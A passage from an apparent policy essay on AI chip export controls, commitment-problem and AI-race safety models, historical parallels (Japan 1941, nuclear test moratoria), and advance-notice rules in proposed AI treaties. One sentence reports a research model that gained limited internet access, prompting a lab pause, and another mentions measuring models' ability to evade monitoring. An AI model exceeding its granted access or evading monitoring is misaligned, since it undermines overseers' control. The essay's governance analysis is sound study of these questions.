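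Political scientists call the side that is losing relative power the declining state, even if its absolute power is growing, and call its rival the rising state. In a chip race, the controller is the rising state, even though it is already ahead.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. One explanation from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, is the commitment problem: both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can stop that from happening. The version by Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, rests on four premises:

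1. The two sides are dividing a benefit that continues over time, and neither can bind itself to a future division.
2. Each side can use force, or some other kind of power, to secure a share of the future benefit.
3. Using that power destroys part of the benefit.
4. The share that each side could secure changes over time.

To keep the peace, the rising side must offer at least as much as the declining side could secure by acting now. It can hand over everything available today and promise a generous share of the future. But once it is stronger it will be able to take more for itself, so the declining side will discount the promise. If power is shifting fast enough, today's payment and the believable part of the promise don't add up to enough. Powell shows that this happens when

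δR₂ − R₁ > W − (R₁ + D₁)

R₁ and R₂ are what the rising side could secure by using its power now and in the next period, respectively. D₁ is what the declining side could secure now, W is the total value of present and future benefits, and δ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The left-hand side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right-hand side is what the two competitors save by not fighting.

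The condition is simpler when the states are very patient and power shifts only once. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefit and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, bargaining fails when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the benefit, bargaining fails only when that chance rises by more than 25 percentage points.

Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. It can have this fear even if it doesn't expect an attack and neither side misunderstands the other.

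Applying this to AI chips takes some guesswork. If each country's chance of prevailing matched its share of the two countries' combined compute, the complete cut-off in the earlier example would lower the target's chance from 17 to 7 per cent in the first year. That ten-point shift would satisfy the condition only if fighting destroyed less than about 9 per cent of what is at stake, and a war between nuclear powers would destroy far more. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger becomes serious as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If states expected that to shift their chances by 50 points, the condition would hold for any war that destroyed less than a third of what is at stake.

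Measures short of war require much less sacrifice than war, but they fit Powell's premises badly because they rarely guarantee a share of future benefits. A mineral embargo works only while the government keeps it in place. A laboratory that rushes out a model before its chips become outdated has a good model for perhaps a year.

### Acting early, waiting and bargaining

The target's chips and its other leverage are probably worth most at the start of the window. It can run its most ambitious training jobs while its hardware is still competitive, or restrict exports of minerals before the controller finds other suppliers. Acting early risks provoking stricter controls. Waiting makes sense if domestic factories can replace the lost imports before the stockpile runs out.

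Waiting is attractive to the controller as long as the target can't replace what it has lost. If the controller expects the target to replace it, the controller has a reason to tighten its controls early, for instance by banning the servicing of scanners before Chinese technicians learn to do the work.

A bargain would probably trade chips or tools for some concession from the target. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving away part of the source of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Chips could serve the same purpose. A promise of future licences is weak, because Washington has allowed and then banned one Nvidia model after another, but it can't easily take back a chip that is already running in China. But by supplying chips, the controller would give up some of the lead that the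 control was supposed to create.

Beijing's decision to hold back imports of the H200 is evidence that it does not expect its position to weaken quickly, since a government that did would probably have accepted the chips. Beijing may believe that its position will improve with time, and it has some grounds for that. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming for roughly 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. If Chinese leaders expect to reach that target, they will see Washington as the side with limited time to act before its advantage shrinks.

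In Powell's model, both sides agree on which of them is rising. It seems reasonable to infer that both can wait if each thinks it is rising, and that both have reason to hurry if each thinks it is declining.

### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan had years of warning before it lost access to American oil. Okazaki and Okubo (2024), in *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*, describe how the United States restricted aircraft parts from 1938, then aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940, and copper and nickel in early 1941. British officials had concluded in 1937 that sanctions would take one or two years to work, even with American help, because Japan had large oil reserves. The gradual restrictions also strengthened the hawks in Tokyo, who thought Japan could manage for a while and then become self-sufficient by seizing Western colonies in Southeast Asia.

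In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets within days and effectively stopped oil exports on 1 August. The embargo cut off 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009).

Japan had stockpiled about 54 million barrels, of which it reserved 29 million for the navy, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank. It was using more than 32 million barrels a year and making only about 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel. The runway was therefore

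54 ÷ (32 − 3) = 1.9 years

Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, that Japanese officials reached similar figures. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the economic planning board, expected Japan to collapse within two years because of the blockade. Admiral Osami Nagano told the Emperor that the navy had enough oil for a year and a half of war.

The government then set itself a series of deadlines:

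| Date in 1941 | Decision or request |
|---|---|
| 6 September | Continue talks, but be ready for war by the end of October |
| 24 September | Army and navy chiefs ask for a decision by 15 October |
| 5 November | Go to war if talks fail by 25 November, later extended to 29 November |
| 1 December | Go to war |

At its 1941 rate of use, Japan still had about four-fifths of its oil on 1 December, four months into the embargo. But it needed oil to fight its way to the wells of the Dutch East Indies, so it had to decide early enough to secure new supplies before its stockpile ran out, with a margin for setbacks. The best season for military operations was also approaching, and the army worried that delay would expose it to a Soviet attack in Manchuria.

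The Americans, by contrast, had reason to wait. In November, General Leonard Gerow, the army's chief war planner, argued for a temporary agreement because even a short peace would let the United States finish its defences in the Philippines. Washington drafted an offer but dropped it after China protested sharply.

Both sides could see the deadline coming. Two months into the embargo, Time magazine wrote that Japan had to move before its oil ran out or give up its imperial ambitions. They still failed to make a deal, but this is only modest evidence for the commitment problem, because the talks failed largely over terms. Washington wanted Japan to leave China, and General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, refused. Record also gives Japanese pride much of the blame. The two governments never came close enough to an agreement to test whether they would trust each other to keep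 it.

Japan's case is much better evidence that a shrinking stock can force a government to choose by a particular date. The stock didn't determine the choice, since Nagano used his oil figures to argue for leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States.

### Why AI chips are different from oil

Japan's fleet would eventually have stopped without new oil, because ships use up their fuel. A chip can keep computing for years, so if China got no new chips, its data centres would keep running while its share of the world's compute declined. Beijing would therefore have no obvious deadline for a decision.

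High-bandwidth memory is a closer match, because Huawei uses it up as it makes chips. But when Huawei ran short, it partly switched to a design with slower memory, and a warship could not make a similar change in a few months.

Japan could also hope to capture oil wells and pump from them. A country that seized a chip factory in Taiwan would still depend on foreign firms for spare parts, materials and service, and the factory might not survive the fighting. That makes force less useful for getting chips, although a government might want Taiwan for other reasons.

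The United States also demanded much more in 1941. Japan had to choose between losing most of its oil and giving up much of its empire. The chip controls do not restrict most of China's trade, and China can retaliate by restricting minerals. Nuclear weapons also make war far more dangerous. A chip shortage could still make a crisis worse, but the Japanese case gives little reason to expect that a shortage alone would start a war.

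### Time to replace imports, and a reason to

A stockpile can give a country time to develop its own suppliers. It can also make that work seem less urgent, because a factory with good foreign machines has little reason to try worse domestic ones. A sudden cut-off would give the country a strong motive to develop suppliers but very little time to do it.

The Chinese government had been spending heavily on domestic chipmaking since 2014, with disappointing results. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says that domestic firms supplied only 10 to 15 per cent of China's chipmaking equipment before the controls. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the official target of 30 per cent. CSIS attributes the increase to the controls, which made Chinese customers fear losing their foreign suppliers.

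The timing supports that explanation, but CSIS acknowledges that it lacks comprehensive data, and no one can observe what would have happened without controls. The government also introduced purchasing mandates. According to James, from the end of 2025 at least half of the equipment for new factory capacity had to come from domestic firms.

The domestic share can also rise when a buying rush ends, because foreign purchases fall. Suppose Chinese factories spend 75 units on foreign tools and 25 on domestic ones. If they have stocked up and cut their foreign purchases to 60, domestic sales need to grow by only 29 per cent, to 32.3, for the domestic share to reach 35 per cent. In a market of constant size, they would have to grow by 40 per cent. China's total spending on tools did fall in 2025 from its record in 2024, but domestic sales still grew. The revenue of AMEC, one of the main Chinese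 toolmakers, rose by more than 30 per cent.

Individual companies are a better test of urgency. YMTC, which makes flash memory, lost access to American tools and servicing in 2022, and CXMT lost American tools around the start of 2025. American Affairs reports that YMTC has carried on without them and that CXMT has become a key testing ground for domestic toolmakers. Both could still buy some equipment from other foreign suppliers, so these examples don't show the effect of a complete cut-off.

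Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress in lithography. According to James, Chinese firms supplied more than 40 per cent of tools for etching and thin-film deposition in 2025, but only 18 per cent for lithography. Technical difficulty probably matters more here than any loss of urgency, though China's large purchases of Dutch scanners may have reduced the pressure to develop its own. China has never been able to import extreme ultraviolet machines, and its own prototype has still not produced a chip.

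### Chinese immersion scanners and Huawei's role

A stock of foreign scanners can help chipmakers test domestic ones, as with China's first immersion scanners. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It took in engineers from the state scanner maker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The first machines were due to go to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong for testing. Factories that already run ASML scanners can keep selling chips while they test the new machines. They can also compare the results wafer by wafer, whereas a factory without working scanners would have to debug everything at once.

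The machines reportedly print 28 nm features in a single exposure and can reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Neither figure comes with data on speed or accuracy, and the Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng design to a scanner that ASML introduced in 2008. James says late parts from Japanese suppliers limit production to about five machines in 2026. The United States and Japan could therefore still interrupt production with another export control.

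Even if Aishengna met both targets, it would have built only 25 scanners by the end of 2027, about 7 per cent of the number that ASML has delivered to China. In the earlier example of a servicing ban, where 10 per cent of machines fail each year, China would lose 34 scanners in the first year, and 20 new ones would not be enough to replace them. A few dozen new scanners could be enough for AI chips, which need a small part of the fleet, but only if those machines can make 7 nm wafers with a good yield.

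A toolmaker needs a customer willing to run an inferior machine long enough to improve it, but most factories would rather buy from ASML. Money alone did not solve this problem, but Huawei helps. It designs chips, is building its own factories and leads a network of roughly 2,000 companies, including about 30 organisations that work on advanced lithography. James describes Huawei coordinating a programme of more than 3,000 researchers on extreme ultraviolet lithography. Huawei's role also has drawbacks. According to American Affairs, it has recruited aggressively from the rest of the industry, and SMIC has come under pressure to push its machines beyond their intended limits to make Huawei's chips.

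The controls seem to have given Chinese factories a reason to buy domestic tools, which years of subsidies had not done. But China is still short of high-bandwidth memory and can build only a handful of scanners, so *Innovation under Pressure* goes too far in concluding that the American strategy of targeting choke points "has now been shown to have failed".

Fear of a future cut-off alone created much of this urgency, while factories could still import. A long warning with generous sales may therefore be the worst combination for the controller, because it gives the target a reason to replace imports and time to do it. Resuming sales might not reverse the effect, because Chinese factories would have to believe that the sales would continue, and Washington has no good way to assure them of that.

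### Safety and the size of a lead

A race can also be dangerous because the competitors neglect safety. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

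Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Accepting defeat is at least as good if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can safely choose

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

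With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. Halving the lead to 0.2 lowers the safety level to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

A larger lead is therefore safer in this model, but a control might also increase enmity. If it raised both the lead and the enmity by half, the leader's safety level would not change. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) uses a different model, in which a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In that model, a laggard uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is both very hostile and fairly capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a simplified race often chose the unsafe option, even at high risk to themselves.

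### Knowing the rival's capability

Better information does not always make a race safer. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams, where μ is the highest possible capability. A higher μ means skill matters more relative to taking risks.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
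| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing take the fewest risks, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether it is safer for teams to know about each other depends on the circumstances.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model by adding luck. The chance that a state wins is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

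Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and 88 per cent if m is 10. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. Nobody knows the value of m for AI, but it is probably low if a lead of several months gives no lasting advantage. In that case, openness about chip stocks would tend to make the race safer.

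### When a delay hides the size of a lead

Stockpiles can make a controller misjudge its lead. The controller may underestimate the lead it is about to have if the target's models stay good while its supply of new chips has collapsed, and it may overestimate its current lead if the target has hidden large stocks.

Neither model deals with this directly. In both, states know either a capability's exact level or only its possible range. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer by assuming that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. The table below applies Armstrong and colleagues' formula to mistaken beliefs, with an enmity of 0.8. It is an inference from their model and assumes that the laggard knows the real gap and the leader's safety level.

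| Real lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Laggard | Just over 70% |

A leader that underestimates its lead still wins, but takes a much greater risk of disaster than it needed to. If it overestimates its lead, it gives up too much of it for safety, and the laggard overtakes by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. The risk of disaster is then slightly lower than if the leader had known the truth, but the leader loses the race. A government that cares mostly about winning will therefore prefer to underestimate its lead, even though that mistake is more dangerous for everyone else.

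The United States made that mistake about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Soviet leadership hoped the Americans would give up, but the Americans rushed to build their own missiles. By 1961, when the United States discovered its error, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

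Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to show how a state that thinks it is behind takes more risks. But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead. Better information about a rival's stock may arrive too late to stop a programme that already has money, factories and political support.

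## Advance notice in agreements to limit AI

The United States and China could slow their race by agreeing on limits, such as a maximum size for training runs. Negotiating a limit takes time, and a laboratory that expects one can use that time to do what the limit would forbid, much as chip buyers stockpile before an export control. But other kinds of notice in agreements can make cheating harder.

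### Notice of a start, an exit or a risky activity

Start notice is the warning period before a limit takes effect. Exit notice is how long a party must keep to an agreement's limits after announcing that it will leave. Activity notice means telling partners before doing something sensitive, such as launching a missile or starting a large training run.

| Kind of notice | Who gains time | Examples |
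|---|---|---|
| Start | The parties that the limit will restrict | Five weeks for the 1972 freeze on new missile silos; almost 21 months for the 1974 cap on nuclear tests |
| Exit | The partners left behind | Three months to a year in most arms treaties |
| Activity | Partners who may want to check or object | 24 hours for missile launches (1988); 42 days for large military exercises in Europe (1986) |

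Advance notice of when limits will start is the kind most likely to cause a rush. Notice that a country will leave the agreement, or that a laboratory plans a large training run, mainly helps the other side. But the country can spend the notice period preparing, and the laboratory reveals to its rivals what they will soon have to match.

### Nuclear tests before a deadline

On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The pause would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin. According to the US Department of Energy's official list, American scientists exploded 40 devices in the ten weeks between the announcement and the start of the pause, the last ones on 30 October. They had exploded 32 in all of 1957.

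Britain also carried out several more tests. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in March, just after finishing a series. It resumed on 30 September and conducted more than a dozen tests, including two in early November, after the talks had opened.

It is hard to explain 40 American tests in ten weeks without the deadline, although some would probably have taken place anyway, and about half of those in Nevada were safety experiments, which checked that an accident would not set off a nuclear explosion.

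The weapons designers were stockpiling knowledge, and a halt to nuclear tests could not erase what they had learned in October. A limit on AI training likewise would not undo training already completed, so the 1958 rush is a closer parallel for such a limit than any stockpile of oil or memory chips.

American and Soviet leaders signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Article I capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. In the three months before that date, the United States carried out several tests of more than 200 kilotons.

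A rush before a limit takes effect reduces what the limit achieves, but the limit can still be worth having. Both agreements survived the rush of nuclear tests that preceded them. The 1958 moratorium lasted almost three years, and after the second rush both governments said they would respect the 150-kiloton cap, even though the treaty did not formally enter into force until 1990.

### Notice before leaving

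The 1958 nuclear test moratorium consisted of parallel promises with no withdrawal clause. In December 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce it first. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, exploded a device within days, and had carried out more than 50 tests by early November. The United States conducted an underground test in two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy later cited the secret Soviet preparations when he ruled out another moratorium without inspections.

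Formal treaties usually require countries to give notice before they withdraw. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 each required six months' notice.

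The United States gave the full six months' notice before leaving the ABM and INF treaties, and used the time to prepare. Its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later it began building missile interceptor silos in Alaska. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty in August 2019, it tested a type of missile that the treaty had banned.

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea found a way to give almost none. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the announcement one day before the three months ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and declared that it needed only one more day. It conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

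The value of exit notice therefore depends on what partners can do with it. Six months is plenty of time to negotiate or to begin a matching programme, but that much notice does much less to stop a country that has already done most of the work. The INF and ABM treaties did not require a party to dismantle anything before leaving.

### The dispute over existing stocks

Governments have tried since the 1990s to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. In 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon reported to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed forum in Geneva, that its members agreed on a mandate to negotiate the ban. They disagreed on whether the ban should cover material they already had. Shannon's compromise left the question out of the mandate and let any country raise it during the talks.

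Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. It can do this alone because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus. The established nuclear powers and India want the treaty to cover only future production, and Pakistan objects that this would make India's advantage in existing material permanent. Three decades of talks have given Pakistan, the country with the most to lose from a cut-off, a long warning of a possible ban, and it has used the time to build up its stock. It has continued to produce fissile material and has added plutonium reactors at Khushab.

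An AI agreement could face the same dispute. In the dataset described earlier, American supercomputers had about five times the computing power of Chinese ones. If both countries stopped adding chips, they would preserve that ratio, and Beijing could raise nearly the same objection as Pakistan. A cap on the size of a training run is less one-sided. The country with more chips could do more runs and serve more users, but it could not lawfully train a bigger model.

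### Start dates, chips and exit in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

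The draft relies heavily on advance notice of activities. Before any run above 10²² operations, a government would have to report the code, the data and the expected amount of computing, and inspectors from both leading countries would have to approve the run in writing. Parties would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a demand, and in the meantime officials could search anyone leaving the site.

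The treaty would ban large training runs as soon as it entered into force, but countries would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. For up to four months, inspectors would therefore be enforcing the ban without a complete list of chips. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. If those 1,000 chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 120 days, they could do about four times as much training as the ban allows.

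A staged start would apply to the largest sites first. The commentary on the draft gives the example of 10 days for data centres with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. A drawback, according to the commentary, is that this could give governments more chances to hide smaller clusters.

All these deadlines run from entry into force, which can come long after the first signature. Washington and Moscow signed the START I nuclear treaty in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. A laboratory could use a gap that long to train new models, because the draft lets people keep using any model that exists when the agreement enters into force. It bans only substantial further training of those models, above 10²³ operations. A ban on using them would be impractical, since anyone can copy a model whose weights are already public. But the same rule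 would let a laboratory keep using a huge model it finished the day before entry into force.

Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to police the use of models as well as training. That is a good reason to start soon, but it also means that a rush to train models before the limits take effect could do a lot of damage.

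The draft agreement's exit clause is stricter than those of the nuclear treaties. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, within those 12 months, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Compliance would remove the advantage that the United States gained by preparing to leave the missile treaties, but a government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence is unlikely to surrender its chips first. The draft's last resort is sabotage or military force, and its commentary acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

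One alternative in the commentary is mutual kill switches that would let each side permanently shut off the other's chips. A kill switch would shorten the response time from months to minutes, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use it in an unrelated dispute.

The draft also lets the coalition limit yearly chip production, to stop countries from stockpiling chips that would help them move faster after a withdrawal.

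### Are advanced chips hard to stockpile?

Another proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, relies on chips becoming outdated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how countries could import large numbers of state-of-the-art AI chips only if an international agency confirmed that they regulated AI properly. Companies would first notify their government of the largest training runs, and might later need its approval.

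The threat of losing access to chips is supposed to keep countries compliant. Belfield writes that "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile" because each generation is out of date within years or even months. A country that broke the rules would soon fall behind.

For staying at the frontier, this claim agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a 50 per cent stockpile delayed a country's relative decline by less than five months. The claim is much weaker when applied to danger, because old chips can still train a model that reaches a fixed level of capability.

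If the wider agreement led governments to restrict new chips or slow research on them, stored chips would lose value more slowly, which would make hoarding chips before the agreement began more attractive.

Countries that expected to fail the agency's checks would have the strongest reason to buy early. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the rules. They could order extra chips while the agency was still writing its standards, unless exporters limited sales. A chip registry would at least reveal such orders, and Belfield says reports from only six companies would be enough to start one.

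### Waiting for better verification

Governments might want to delay an agreement's start until they can check compliance remotely. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI. The ones most useful for verifying a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, were also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

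The total is five and a half to eight years, longer than any start notice in the nuclear treaties above. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the new meters. Ansari also warns that chipmaking is becoming less concentrated, which would make the meters harder to impose by the time they were ready.

A treaty could start sooner with cruder methods. Power meters can detect a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. The MIRI draft would begin with on-site inspectors and require owners to switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't adequately check, which is expensive for the owners but needs no new technology.

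### A training cap announced six months ahead

Suppose governments announce on 1 January that from 1 July no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory has 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft rates each at 990 trillion operations a second, and in practice the laboratory gets 40 per cent of that. Using every chip, it can perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or 6.2 × 10²⁶ by the deadline.

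The laboratory would normally use 30 per cent of its computing power for its largest model. To beat the deadline, it raises that to 90 per cent by postponing smaller experiments and turning customers away.

| | Ordinary plan | Rush |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model finished by 1 July | 1.9 times the cap | 5.6 times the cap |
| Time until a run at the cap can match it, with sixfold yearly gains in efficiency | 4 months | 11 to 12 months |
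| The same, with threefold gains | 7 months | 19 months |
| The same, with no gains | Never | Never |

Even without a rush, six months' notice lets the laboratory finish a model almost twice as large as the cap allows, and the rush triples the model's size.

The stricter the agreement is about research, the longer this advantage lasts and the more a laboratory gains by finishing a large model before the agreement takes effect. If research continues freely, developers who obey the cap catch up within a year or so. The MIRI draft would restrict research on better algorithms. If that restriction worked perfectly, nobody could ever lawfully match the rushed model.

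Buying chips would help less in the short run. An extra 5,000 a month would give the laboratory 30,000 more by July, but because they would arrive gradually, they would add only about 15 per cent to the training it could do by then. After July, the laboratory could use them to serve more customers. If the country left the agreement, having 130,000 chips instead of 100,000 would also cut the time the laboratory needs to reach 10²⁶ operations at its rushed pace from about 32 days to 25.

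Trained models are much easier to store than chips. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A laboratory can also use a large stored model to write training data for smaller ones that stay under the cap. Inspectors might notice this if they saw all the training data, as the MIRI draft requires for larger runs, but not if they saw only the number of operations.

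The example assumes that the laboratory has enough good data and can use most of its chips for a single run. A hurried run may also fail, and a laboratory that skips its usual smaller experiments is more likely to waste the whole six months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors give up safety to win a close race. A deadline could lead a laboratory to do the same even without a close rival.

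### Limits tied to capability

A limit can also depend on what models can do instead of starting on a fixed date. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

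OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability of one in eight (using a geometric average), its perplexity is 8. Lower is better. The measure is closely related to pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^(loss)

Anthropic replied within days. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the company's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, when they practise tasks and receive rewards. Loss is also easy to game, and limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

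凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan wants laboratories to also track finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

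The worry about reinforcement learning has a precedent in arms control. The 1972 freeze stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building new silos but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries went on to fit their missiles with several warheads each.

Under a capability limit, laboratories would not need to finish a training run by a particular day, but they could still rush to prepare for the next one. Each laboratory that reached the limit could stockpile chips and data so that it could start its next run as soon as its safeguards were approved. Laboratories that were behind could keep catching up until they reached the same limit. This would shrink the leader's lead and leave it less time for safety work, unless followers had to meet equally strict conditions.

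Developers can forecast a model's loss before a large training run, so they could warn others months before they expected to cross a limit. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover this way because a laboratory can add more of it to a model it has already trained. A sensible rule would require notice before major reinforcement learning as well as before pretraining.

### Pauses and talks in 2026

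Many people in the industry want limits to apply to everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow the race alone. OpenAI has also called for coordination that could include "slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

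OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work twice in 2026. It announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Constantin quotes the company as saying the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The pauses are good evidence that a laboratory doesn't need six months to stop training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Governments may still need months to pass laws and train inspectors, which is a reason to delay full verification, but training could stop first. The pauses are weaker evidence about agreements, because OpenAI chose when to stop and resume, and it had no partner whose compliance it needed to check.

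After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. President Trump said after meeting President Xi in November that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Such a vague remark gives laboratories little reason to hurry. If the talks turned to training limits, laboratories would have warning from the first credible leak, perhaps years before a treaty. The incident channel could become useful sooner, because the two governments could also use it to announce large training runs in advance.

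### Preventing a rush

Negotiators have several ways to reduce what a laboratory gains from start notice. The table applies them to the 10²⁶ cap.

| Remedy | Effect on the laboratory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline date of 1 January | It may not use an oversized model finished later | Penalises work that was lawful at the time |
| Limits on stocks | It must give up surplus chips or oversized models | Countries with the most may refuse to sign |
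| Declared inventories | It can still rush, but partners can see its chips | Exposes secrets and invites false declarations |
| Interim freeze from 1 January | It must stop runs that would exceed the cap | Partners have little means of checking at first |
| Start after one week | It can exceed the cap only with a run already well advanced | Little time for laws, inspectors or correcting mistakes |

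Setting a baseline date before an agreement is signed has worked in the past. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so a country could not gain that status with a last-minute test. But India, which first tested in 1974, has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, measured cuts against 1986 output. To accommodate the Soviet Union, negotiators let countries add output from certain factories already under construction to their baselines.

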